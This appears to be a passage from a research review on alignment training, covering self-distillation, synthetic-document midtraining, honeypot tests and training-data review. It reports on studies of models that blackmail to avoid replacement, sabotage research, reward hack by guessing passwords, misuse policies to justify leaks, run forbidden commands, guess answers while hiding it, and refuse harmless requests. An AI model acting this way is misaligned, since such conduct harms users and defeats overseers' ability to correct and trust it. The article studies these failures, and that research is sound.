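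Their first fix is to stop the student's responses while the teacher can still rescue them. Every 50 steps, they measure the rescue rate at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and set the limit to the longest length with a rate of at least 75 percent. The limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 at step 50. This raised the share of harmful requests that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights handled safely from 83.5 to 86.1 percent. A fixed limit of 512 tokens achieved 85.1 percent, so most of this modest gain did not depend on measuring the rescue rate.

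Their second repair helped more than the first. About 8 percent of tokens accounted for 80 percent of the difference between teacher and student, but 71 percent of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. They included punctuation and choices between near-synonyms such as "approach" and "handle". Liu and colleagues had a language model list words that signal a turn toward safety, such as "But" where the student would have continued with "Then". They trained only on positions that matched the lists, about seven per response. Together, the two repairs raised the safety figure to 91.2 percent.

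In that model, needless refusals stayed at about 6 percent. In a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights, they reached 14.6 percent, compared with 5.4 percent after ordinary self-distillation and 1.4 percent before any safety training. Liu and colleagues' teacher also has little to interpret, because its prompt states that the request is harmful and that the teacher must refuse. The requests therefore need labels before training, and a harmless request mislabeled as harmful would teach the student to refuse it.

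### The checks that remain

Wu and colleagues filter the training requests without judging any answers. For each request x, the student writes an answer y_S without the policy and the teacher writes an answer y_T with it. The filter calculates

s(x) = ℓ(y_S) − ℓ(y_T),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer. A high score means that the student finds its own answer much more natural than the teacher's. The filter keeps the requests with the highest scores. Compared with a random selection of the same size, this raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 74 to 88 percent on one benchmark and from 72 to 84 percent on another.

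The filter finds requests where the policy changes the answer, for better or worse. A teacher that badly misreads the policy can produce a high score. If the student and teacher make the same mistake on a request, the request scores close to zero and the filter tends to discard it.

| Method | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Researchers revise constitutions after testing early models | No grading of answers | A judge model infers traits; tests of adversarial prompts and general ability |
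| Dhoot and colleagues | Researchers exclude the main test's format from the prompts | No grading of answers | Choices between gambles; tests of other traits and general ability |
| Wu and colleagues | A filter selects requests by how much the policy changes the answer | No grading of answers | Tests of safety, needless refusal and general ability |
| Wen and colleagues | A judge model selects answers for training the teacher; people inspect some images | Length and variety of answers; one version adds a reward model | Comparisons with the original model; tests of safety and general ability |
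| Liu and colleagues | A language model compiles the lists of safety-relevant words | A classifier measures the rescue rate | Tests of safety, needless refusal and reasoning |

A developer can also test the prompted teacher before training, which takes only a prompt and some questions. This could have exposed the short, cautious answers that Wen and colleagues found. The results apply to less of the run when the teacher changes during training. At each step, Wu and colleagues blend 99 percent of the teacher's weights with 1 percent of the student's, so after 50 steps the original weights make up only about 60 percent of the teacher. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced their teacher with the current student every 100 steps. Safety improved from 83.5 to 91.6 percent, but the average reasoning score fell from 60.5 to 55.4.

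People can also inspect the student's own responses. Liu and colleagues' training run produces 6,400 of them, few enough for people to read a useful sample. But in the first 50 steps, each response stops after 128 tokens, usually before the student has finished reasoning. A reader would see how the student begins to think about a harmful request, but not what it would tell the user.

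## How much is saved, and what did grading behavior verify?

Grading thousands of responses takes money and time, so alignment training could become much cheaper if developers can do without grading. The large savings researchers have reported are in the number of example conversations, not in total cost. Developers who skip grading also lose some evidence about how their models behave, though grading may never have provided as much evidence as it seemed to.

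### What the savings figures count

Li and colleagues measured the savings with their test of an email agent that can harm its company to avoid replacement. They finetuned Qwen models on 1,250 to 80,000 example conversations, with and without 41 million tokens of midtraining on documents about the spec. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less finetuning data to reach a similar rate of misbehavior. For Qwen3-32B, the factor was about 60 when the conversations contained only answers and about 10 when they also contained written reasoning.

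The advantage of midtraining shrank as the number of conversations grew. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehavior even without midtraining. A harder test might still have separated the two versions, since neither had much room to improve on this one. Li and colleagues trained only one model at each data size, so the exact factors are uncertain.

Baines and colleagues found a similar limit with their fictional AI clerks. After 8,192 finetuning examples, their models had fully learned the five rules the examples covered, with or without earlier training on documents about the rules. Training on documents therefore seems to save the most when good examples are scarce.

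The factors also apply to only one kind of data, the conversations. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, 80,000 of them come to 40 million tokens, about as much text as the midtraining used, so the developer would have replaced one large body of generated text with another. The conversations were examples for the model to imitate, not grades, so the experiment does not show how many graded responses midtraining could replace in RL.

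A developer who relies on a small finetuning set has fewer examples to check but has to check them more carefully, because each one matters more. Baines and colleagues found that 164 contrary examples among 8,192 were enough to reverse a preference that 190 million tokens of documents had instilled.

### What the documents cost

Generating the documents is cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 20 million tokens. At that rate, 41 million tokens would cost about $160, and 300 million, close to the size of Anthropic's largest set, would cost about $1,200. Stronger models and repeated rewriting raise the price. Google DeepMind recommends that developers on a budget use the most expensive models only to critique and rewrite the documents, which its researchers consider the most important step to get right.

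Staff time is probably a larger expense. The same researchers spent "many FTE weeks" (weeks of full-time work) adapting the method to Gemini 3 Flash without a positive result from midtraining. Their models often lost much of their general ability. Midtraining eventually improved results on most of their four safety tests and often added to the benefit of example conversations, but the conversations alone improved results on all four.

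By the time midtraining worked, the researchers had made several changes, such as planning each document in more detail and explaining when one trait should give way to another. They did not test most of these changes separately, so another team can't tell which ones it needs.

A loss of ability also makes safety tests harder to interpret. If a model does not send a blackmail email, it may have declined to, or it may have lost the ability to use the email tool. Google DeepMind's researchers had to work out which had happened. They think starting from a checkpoint that had only been pretrained helped, because midtraining then had no chat skills to erase.

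But when documents come before chat training, a developer who revises the documents has to repeat every later stage. Baines and colleagues gave each midtrained model 100 million tokens of instruction training before finetuning it on the clerks' task. They trained most versions only once because further midtraining runs would have taken too much time and compute. The work may also bring no benefit. OpenAI trained on 340 million tokens without a clear gain in realistic tests.

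### The price of a grade

The cost of a label depends on the task and on whether a person or a model does the labeling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) estimates the 2026 price of one preference between two responses. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) estimates the cost of annotating one training example, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the cost of labeling TikTok comments for hate speech.

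| Label | By a person | By a model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two responses | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 |
| Annotation of one training example | $0.50 to $1 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| Hate speech in one comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |

Bai and colleagues used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-made comparisons for harmlessness. At $1 to $10 each, the human comparisons would cost between $135,000 and $1.35 million. At one cent each, the model-made comparisons would cost about $1,800. Most of the savings on labels therefore came when models replaced people as graders. A developer who already uses AI grades saves far less by giving them up.

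However, the price per label understates what human grading costs. Lambert gives the example of a fairly small preference data contract, which costs about $500,000 over six weeks. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches, and the developer often has to discard much of the early ones because their quality is poor. The training team needs its software and tests ready before the first batch arrives, or the data goes stale. Lambert thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on preference data they never use in a final model.

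Preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer can't buy a large stock of comparisons and use it for years. Replacing the data is expensive, but it also means that someone has looked at what the current model writes. With training documents, a developer can use the same set for several generations of models without anyone looking at how any of them behave.

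Self-distillation might save training steps as well as labels. Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, compared it with graded RL for Baseten, an AI infrastructure company. They used a shortened version of Claude's constitution and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. In self-distillation, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student, while in RL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each response against the constitution for correctness and tone. Both methods used training questions about subjects such as violence and privacy.

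Kirkby and O'Neill tested whether the models would object to nonsense. One question assumed that a steady rise in how often programmers accept AI suggestions would soon take the rate to 100 percent, and asked how to reorganize code review when it did. The model trained with self-distillation rejected more of the 50 nonsense questions after 150 steps than before, while the model trained with RL had not improved after 300 steps. They also rewrote 50 other questions so that they made sense, and neither model refused to answer them.

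The difference may be partly because the teacher provides a signal for every token, while the judge gives each response a single score. But this was one small model on one short test, and a better reward might have closed the gap. Self-distillation without a grader can evidently beat RL with a grader, but that doesn't make it better in general.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Anthropic's work on blackmail shows that a good test score can mean little when the training resembles the test. As a first remedy, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of training scenarios similar to their honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system before a trial that will decide which of them handles all repairs in the region.

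The researchers used a judge model to discard transcripts in which the AI took the unethical option, then finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens. Every remaining transcript showed good behavior in a situation much like the tests, which were three honeypots covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes. The average rate of misbehavior across the three still fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

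They got much better results by changing the responses. They generated them with added instructions in the prompt that encouraged Claude to admit uncertainty, act openly, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people, then removed those instructions before training.

The new responses contained more ethical reasoning. In one, Claude agrees that a performance measure is unfair but refuses to falsify the records, and plans to raise the problem through proper channels. Training on responses like these reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent. A larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

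This training was close to direct behavioral supervision, because the judge's verdicts determined which responses the model learned from. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly, but they report similar effects from RL on the same scenarios.

Training on scenarios like the honeypot test almost eliminated misbehavior on that test, but did not reduce it on a broader automated assessment that the researchers had held out. The model had learned to behave well in one kind of situation, and there was little sign that it would do so elsewhere.

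They then tried a set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier outage, and suggests letting the system act alone only when its actions are minor and easy to reverse. Nobody threatens to replace Claude, and it has no opportunity to sabotage anything.

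| Training data added | Tokens | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result on the honeypots with 28 times less text. That model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on the broader assessment, ahead of the models trained on the small or the large set of honeypot-like scenarios.

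This result can't be credited entirely to the change of scenario, because Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the honeypot rate was 19 percent. The comparison does show that a small dataset unlike the test can do as well on the test as a much larger one built to resemble it.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypot-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

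### Why the score stops being independent evidence

Developers run a honeypot to learn about situations they haven't tested. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer probably has some general reluctance to harm people, which should also affect how it behaves in other situations. Once the model has trained on similar scenarios, it might also score well because it has learned how to respond to honeypots.

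Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy model would pass the test 95 percent of the time, and an untrustworthy one 20 percent. If the model passes, the probability that it is trustworthy rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose that training on similar scenarios raises the pass rates to 99 percent for a trustworthy model and 95 percent for an untrustworthy one. After a pass, the probability is

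(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

The model is now more likely to pass the test, but the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. The training may also have made the model more trustworthy in general, but the developer can no longer use this test to find out. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it reduces their ability to detect misalignment without reducing misalignment much overall.

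Lambert describes a related problem in RL, where a score becomes a less accurate measure of quality as training optimizes for it. For example, if a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, the trained model might write at length whether or not it helps. By the end of training, a high reward partly reflects how well the trained model has learned the reward model's biases, so the developer needs another measure to find out whether the answers improved.

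A test can lose some of its value even if the model never trains on anything like it. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, and the best one may rank first partly because of luck or a peculiarity of those honeypots. They also began the advice dataset by giving Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. By a strict definition, the honeypots were not fully held out for the advice dataset either, so its result on the broader assessment deserves more weight than its honeypot score.

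To limit this problem when they used a test to improve their method, Google DeepMind's researchers relied on an auditor model. The auditor tries to make the trained model violate a given trait over five turns of conversation, and it can escalate or change its approach after each reply. The researchers considered this test much less prone to overfitting than their others because the auditor does not follow a fixed script. But if a developer keeps using the auditor's verdicts to choose methods, those verdicts will gradually become less independent too.

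Good examples can also hide a fault without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more broadly. They finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and 80 percent harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

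In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The repaired models could do well on the standard questions but still misbehaved when asked to format their answers as code. These experiments are small and artificial, and they trained models on examples, not grades. They show that a developer can add good behavior until a model passes the usual test and still leave the original fault in place.

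### What grading did reveal

Claude 4 provides some support for the view that grading never verified much. Its safety training relied mostly on RL from human feedback, in which people's preferences shape the scores. This training consisted of chats and included no agentic tool use. Kutasov and colleagues write that such training had been enough for models used mainly for chat. The training did not prevent Claude 4's blackmail, and the reward did not reveal it. Anthropic discovered the problem through a separate alignment assessment during training.

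The grades might not have helped much even if the training had covered such situations. When the researchers used Anthropic's preference model at the time to select transcripts, they found that it was poor at evaluating these situations. A high reward shows only that the model's behavior met the grader's criteria in the situations that came up in training. Since a developer chooses both the situations and the grader, neither is likely to expose a problem that the developer hasn't thought of.

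Still, graded training makes some serious failures visible early enough for the developer to stop the run or remove a faulty task. Anthropic's staff read their model's training episodes and caught it guessing passwords, even though the reward favored the guesses.

Graded training can also improve behavior that nobody grades. OpenAI's RL on reasoning tasks included no safety training, yet alignment scores rose during it on every chat test except the one for blackmail. In situations unlike those in OpenAI's midtraining documents, additional RL had more effect on alignment than whether the documents described good or bad AIs.

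RL can also teach bad behavior, and indirect training may not prevent it. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that SDF does not protect a model from the broader misalignment that can follow from learning to reward hack. The evaluation used an automated auditor on 101 scenarios and a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that detects misalignment. Developers therefore still have to find and fix faulty rewards.

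Anthropic uses both documents and grades, and its production recipe applies documents, SFT and RL in that order. Kutasov and colleagues report that each step reduces misbehavior in honeypots that differ from the training, and that the benefits add up. Anthropic has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

The variety of the RL environments also mattered. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety environments contained a harmful request from a user and little else. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and the model still only had to converse with a person, but its honeypot scores improved somewhat faster than they did with the original environments. Graded training, like training on documents, can carry over to situations that were not in the training.

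Because RL comes last, the graders see a model that has already trained on the documents and example responses, so they may notice a fault that those earlier stages introduced. But they can only notice it in situations that the RL environments contain. If the documents made the model more willing to deceive a customer in a long negotiation, and no environment included such a negotiation, the RL record would not show the change.

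## What has to be checked before training starts?

When nobody grades a model's answers, more depends on the training text and the constitution used to generate it. Anthropic generated hundreds of millions of tokens from one constitution, so a contradiction in that constitution could reappear in thousands of documents. A developer can look for such faults before training starts, although some of the best ways to find them use models that have already been trained.

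### Contradictions in the constitution

A constitution can ask for two things that no single answer can provide. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. The researchers also generated versions in which the user clearly leans toward one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and they kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

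Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A Claude model then rated how each answer treated each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favor). The disagreement score for a scenario is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' ratings on the first and second value. For example, if five models get ratings of 6, 6, 3, 0 and 0 on one value, the standard deviation is about 2.7. The researchers counted anything from 1.5 up as high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000 the disagreement extended to most of the models.

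Models from different companies may disagree simply because their developers want different things, so the researchers looked for faults in a spec by using five OpenAI models that share a published one. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with the spec. All five models failed this check in 9.7 percent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they disagreed least. When five models give very different answers and none complies, the spec may not allow any answer.

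The spec's instruction to "assume best intentions" can conflict with its safety restrictions. If a user asks for risky information that has legitimate research uses, answering may break the restrictions, but refusing would not be assuming good faith. Other principles are ambiguous, such as the instruction to take an objective point of view. It is unclear what that means when a company asks whether to charge poorer regions less.

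Zhang and colleagues report thousands of contradictions and ambiguities and give examples, but no exact count. Any count would depend heavily on the judges. If one judge's objection were enough to fail an answer, the figure of 9.7 percent would rise to 49.4 percent. The judges' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, the judges disagreed about a homeschooling curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated the omissions themselves as a failure of accuracy.

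A grader and a model that writes training documents both have to interpret the spec. But the model writing the documents may settle an ambiguous point the same way thousands of times without anyone having chosen that reading.

The stress test can also miss faults. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec tells them to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, their disagreement score did not reveal the problem. A developer can use the test to improve the spec for its next model, but only by testing how existing models behave. In this case, finished models wrote twelve answers to each of 410,000 requests, almost five million in all.

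### Bare rules and explained rules

A model can learn badly from a spec that has no contradictions. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values and reasons behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and they trained on the same amount of text for each spec. They then ran their email-agent test.

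Training on the bare rules introduced a fault the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety policies to justify a harmful action. For example, a model might cite a rule about protecting the company as a reason to leak a document that could prevent the model's replacement. The table shows how often policy misuse occurred.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
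| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

A spec with explanations prevented more policy misuse than an equally long spec with subrules, so length can't explain the difference. The difference was small on Qwen3-32B because even the bare rules rarely led to misuse. These results come from one kind of test, so explanations may not work better everywhere.

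Adding more detailed rules, the obvious response to an ambiguous spec, helped here, but explaining the reasons for the rules helped more. Explanations also give a reviewer more to check, since they can be wrong or conflict with another rule. A reviewer who read the five bare rules would have had little reason to expect a model to use them as excuses.

### Patterns across many examples

A set of training examples can teach the wrong thing even when every example is good. Google DeepMind researchers wanted Gemini 3 Flash to show "appropriate agency", which includes asking for clarification when a request is unclear. They generated conversations in which the model did this, and each was reasonable by itself. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

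The researchers attribute this to the training examples, which all showed the trait in a situation that called for it. Since the set contained few situations that didn't call for it, the model could reduce its training loss by learning to always show the trait. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped with this kind of problem because many of its requests had nothing to do with the traits.

They also built a three-step procedure to find overrepresented patterns before training:

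1. Scan. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features of their structure, rhetoric or behavior.
2. Cluster. The procedure merges duplicates and keeps only features that turned up in more than one scan.
3. Autorate. Each remaining feature becomes a question for a grader model, called an autorater, which counts how often the feature occurs in a larger sample. It makes one count of clear cases and another that includes looser matches.

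The procedure also works on documents. In its early midtraining data, Google DeepMind often found stories in which a character criticizes something Gemini did, then suddenly realizes that Gemini was right. The researchers suspect that these stories sent the model a confusing signal.

Finding a pattern in the training data is easier than knowing how it affects the model. One of Google DeepMind's models had done worse on a test in which a simulated therapy client tries to get the model to endorse delusions. The scan showed that many training examples opened by validating the user's feelings, which seemed a likely cause. The researchers removed those examples and retrained the model. The share of answers that opened this way fell from 26 to 20 percent, but the model's score on the delusion test barely changed.

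They also removed examples that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise. The share of answers that opened this way fell from 52 to 41 percent, again with little effect on the delusion score. So the scan had correctly identified habits the model was learning from the data, but the researchers had probably guessed wrong about how those habits affected safety. A developer who looked only at the delusion score would not have known that the model's style had changed. Both habits remained common after filtering, so the removed examples were evidently not their only source.

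Google DeepMind's researchers argue that finding such patterns in the data takes fewer resources than discovering them in later tests. That seems right for the clarification habit, which used up a training run. For the delusion score, they still had to retrain and test the model to learn that removing the pattern made no difference.

### The rewriting step

Anthropic's dataset of ethical advice, which matched the best honeypot result with far less text than the alternative, shows how much can depend on a step that happens before training. Kutasov and colleagues produced it as follows:

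1. They divided the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, they generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the user's request.
4. Claude reviewed the request and improved it.
5. Claude answered, with extra instructions in its prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
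6. Claude reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

They used Claude Sonnet 4 to draft the text because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove. The quality of the text therefore depended partly on earlier tests of the models that wrote it.

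The researchers then left out steps to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the rate of misbehavior in honeypots rose from about 1 percent to 2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6, the rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no added training.

The answers from step 5 were not obviously bad. Kutasov and colleagues write that training on better responses helped even when both versions showed correct behavior. A reviewer who checked only for bad advice could have approved both sets, even though one was nearly useless for this purpose. Comparing each answer closely with the constitution is more demanding, and in this case it also improved the data. But the researchers learned how important this step was only by training models with and without it.

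Text that looks alarming can also be useful. In work on honeypot-like scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues tried a system prompt telling the model to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals". Such a prompt normally makes the model misbehave more, but training with it placed before well-behaved responses reduced misbehavior more than training without it. A filter that removed every example with a ruthless instruction would have lost this benefit.

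### What "training-data review" means in Claude's system cards

The training-data review in recent system cards for Claude mostly examines what the model wrote during training, rather than checking data beforehand. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sampling several tens of thousands of transcripts from across much of the model's RL training. Other Claude models summarized the transcripts and then condensed those summaries, and staff explored some of the material more freely. The model wrote these transcripts while a grader was scoring it, so training on documents alone would produce none to review.

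The review found behavior that no one could have found by reading documents in advance. In one transcript, a user asks for the total price of three water heaters and wants only a number in reply. The model has no access to the catalog, admits in its reasoning that it is guessing, and answers $8,400. In another, it overwrites a colleague's code fix without asking, on the grounds that the saved changes were not "real". Anthropic saw no clear sign of deceptive actions unrelated to the task.

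In one finding, which resembles the policy misuse that Li and colleagues observed, a system prompt forbade "arbitrary python -c usage", meaning short programs run straight from the command line. The model ran such programs anyway, reasoning that the word "arbitrary" left it some freedom. The instruction was clear enough that a reviewer would probably have approved it.

Other cards include the same kind of review. In the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported its monitoring of behavior during training under a heading that combined reward hacking and training-data review. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used this section to report the guessed passwords and signs that the model was thinking about its grader. It also reported that the reward hacking related to those passwords had spread to computer-use tasks held out from the training. Anthropic describes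 the text that goes into its models much more briefly in both the Sonnet 5 and the 5.1 cards, mentioning cleaning and filtering methods such as deduplication and classification.

### What reading the text can establish

The main advantage of reviewing text is that a language model can read every document in a training set, while a test of behavior samples only a few thousand of the situations a model might meet. Reading the whole set once should also cost less than generating it did, because developers usually pay less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

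Full coverage is valuable because rare examples can matter. The 164 contrary examples that Baines and colleagues gave their fictional clerks, which put profit ahead of the charter, were only 2 percent of the finetuning set. With them, the model followed the charter in 13 percent of the tests where it conflicted with profit, compared with 90 percent without them. A person who read 50 examples at random would have a chance of

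0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

of seeing none of the 164. An automated review of every example could find them all, provided it knew to compare each choice with the charter.

But even a reviewer who found all 164 would have to guess their effect, because nothing in the text indicates that two percent could matter. The effect also depends on what the model has already learned. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe it favorably, but the documents failed to protect them from the wider effects of learning to reward hack. *Shallow Beliefs* found that documents steered later learning predictably when they introduced a new association, and unpredictably when they had to override an old one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad character. A reviewer can't see those older associations in the new documents. In OpenAI's experiment, text about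 well-behaved AIs and text about misbehaving AIs led to similar scores in realistic tests, even though any reviewer could tell the two apart.

A review can therefore show that the text agrees with the constitution, that it contains few known faults and that no obvious pattern dominates it. Failing these checks is a good reason to reject a dataset, but passing them is a weaker reason to trust a model trained on it. Anthropic weighs its own evidence in a similar way in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The company considers it "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes produced severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected. Based on its alignment assessment, which tests the models themselves, it calls such misalignment "unlikely".

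## Can questions about beliefs replace tests of behavior?

The easiest way to check what a model learned from training on documents is to ask it. A developer can put a few hundred questions to the model and have another model judge the answers. This is far less work than building a simulated company with staff, emails and secrets. The answers are a fairly good guide to whether the model absorbed the documents, but they are much less reliable for predicting how it will behave.

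### Testing how deeply a model holds a belief

A model that repeats a claim might only be parroting it, so Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact works like one learned in pretraining. They check whether the model uses the fact when it is only indirectly relevant (generality), keeps to it when challenged (robustness), and processes it as it processes true statements (internal representation).

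They measure generality with practical tasks such as the smart-oven code, with rough numerical estimates, and with questions about the false fact's consequences that don't mention the fact itself. For the cake claim, one of these questions is about safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens. A judge model classifies each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous answers don't count.

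To test robustness, the researchers ask open-ended questions about the fact and then add pressure. One system prompt tells the model that it was just finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, the model has to find the errors in a text that assumes the false fact. In the hardest test, a second model argues against the fact for four turns.

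Testing internal representation requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers used 200 general-knowledge questions to train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a statement was true. They then applied the probe to the implanted facts. A fact passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

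They used these tests to compare SDF with two other ways of implanting their 24 facts. One was prompting, using the best of 20 persuasive system prompts. The other was AlphaEdit, a direct model editing method that rewrites the weights linking a subject to an attribute, such as cakes to 350°F.

| Method | Generality | Robustness | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High | Belief often collapsed | Most facts passed |
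| Direct editing | Low | Low | Poor |
| SDF | High, except for absurd facts | High, except for absurd facts | Most facts passed |

Direct questions are not enough. When the researchers told Llama to pretend that the false facts were true, it did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and failed only when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. Even SDF models could be inconsistent. One that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

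A stricter probe also separated most of the SDF facts from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained the probe to find the false ones. It missed only the most plausible false facts, such as invented events from after the model's training data ended. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the others, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

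In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) argue that behavior alone cannot prove belief, because training can teach a model to say it believes something. They trained a small Qwen model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They then counted how often words like "false" and "mistaken" came up internally while the model answered, using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. False statements brought up many such words in the original model, but in the trained model they brought up about as few as true statements did.

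These tests work well for facts partly because a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F will usually write "450" in a recipe. Beliefs about values are less closely tied to behavior. A model can know that its constitution forbids blackmail, explain why, and still blackmail someone. The more convincing tests of belief depth already test behavior, since the model has to do a task. An equally convincing test of whether a model believes in honesty would have to give it a reason to lie.

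### Recall and behavior

The best evidence for using quick questions in place of behavioral tests comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues trained several models on different sets of constitution documents, then gave them a small amount of generic chat training. The models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. The researchers describe the correlation as high and conclude that the models had partly internalized the constitution instead of just memorizing it.

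However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and training on more text could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail. In that case, recall would be of little use for judging which of two models trained on the same amount of text was safer. Kutasov and colleagues also found that RL improved recall without improving the open-ended answers, and they don't know why.

Google DeepMind's results with Gemini 3 Flash were less encouraging. Its researchers measured recall with abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" A grader model scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a trait the researchers wanted to instill. Their early midtrained models improved on this test but did not reliably show the traits in conversation.

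Recall was also a poor way to compare training methods. Midtraining raised it much more than example conversations did, even though the conversations improved results on more of the safety tests. Recall may therefore be useful for comparing models trained the same way, as Anthropic's were, but misleading for choosing between documents and conversations.

### Beliefs about "Claude" and about "you"

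A model can answer even a question about values differently depending on whether it is asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think." Kutasov and colleagues found this gap, and it did not close when they added chat examples with careful answers based on the constitution. It remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

One explanation is that the documents describe a character called Claude, and a model can learn about that character as it would about any public figure. Claude Sonnet 4's behavior fits this, since it sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. A developer who asks only about "Claude" may be testing how well the model knows the character, not whether it acts as the character. Asking both questions takes almost no effort, and a large difference between the answers is a warning. But the difference does not show which answer, if either,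 guides the model's actions.

### Asking models what they would do

Instead of asking about beliefs, a developer could ask the model to predict its own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with twelve models and nine evaluations, covering behavior such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and giving in to users. In one evaluation, a user disputes the model's correct answers to exam questions, and the evaluation measures how often the model abandons them in each subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon them 0 percent of the time in every subject.

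For each model and evaluation, the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track them at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
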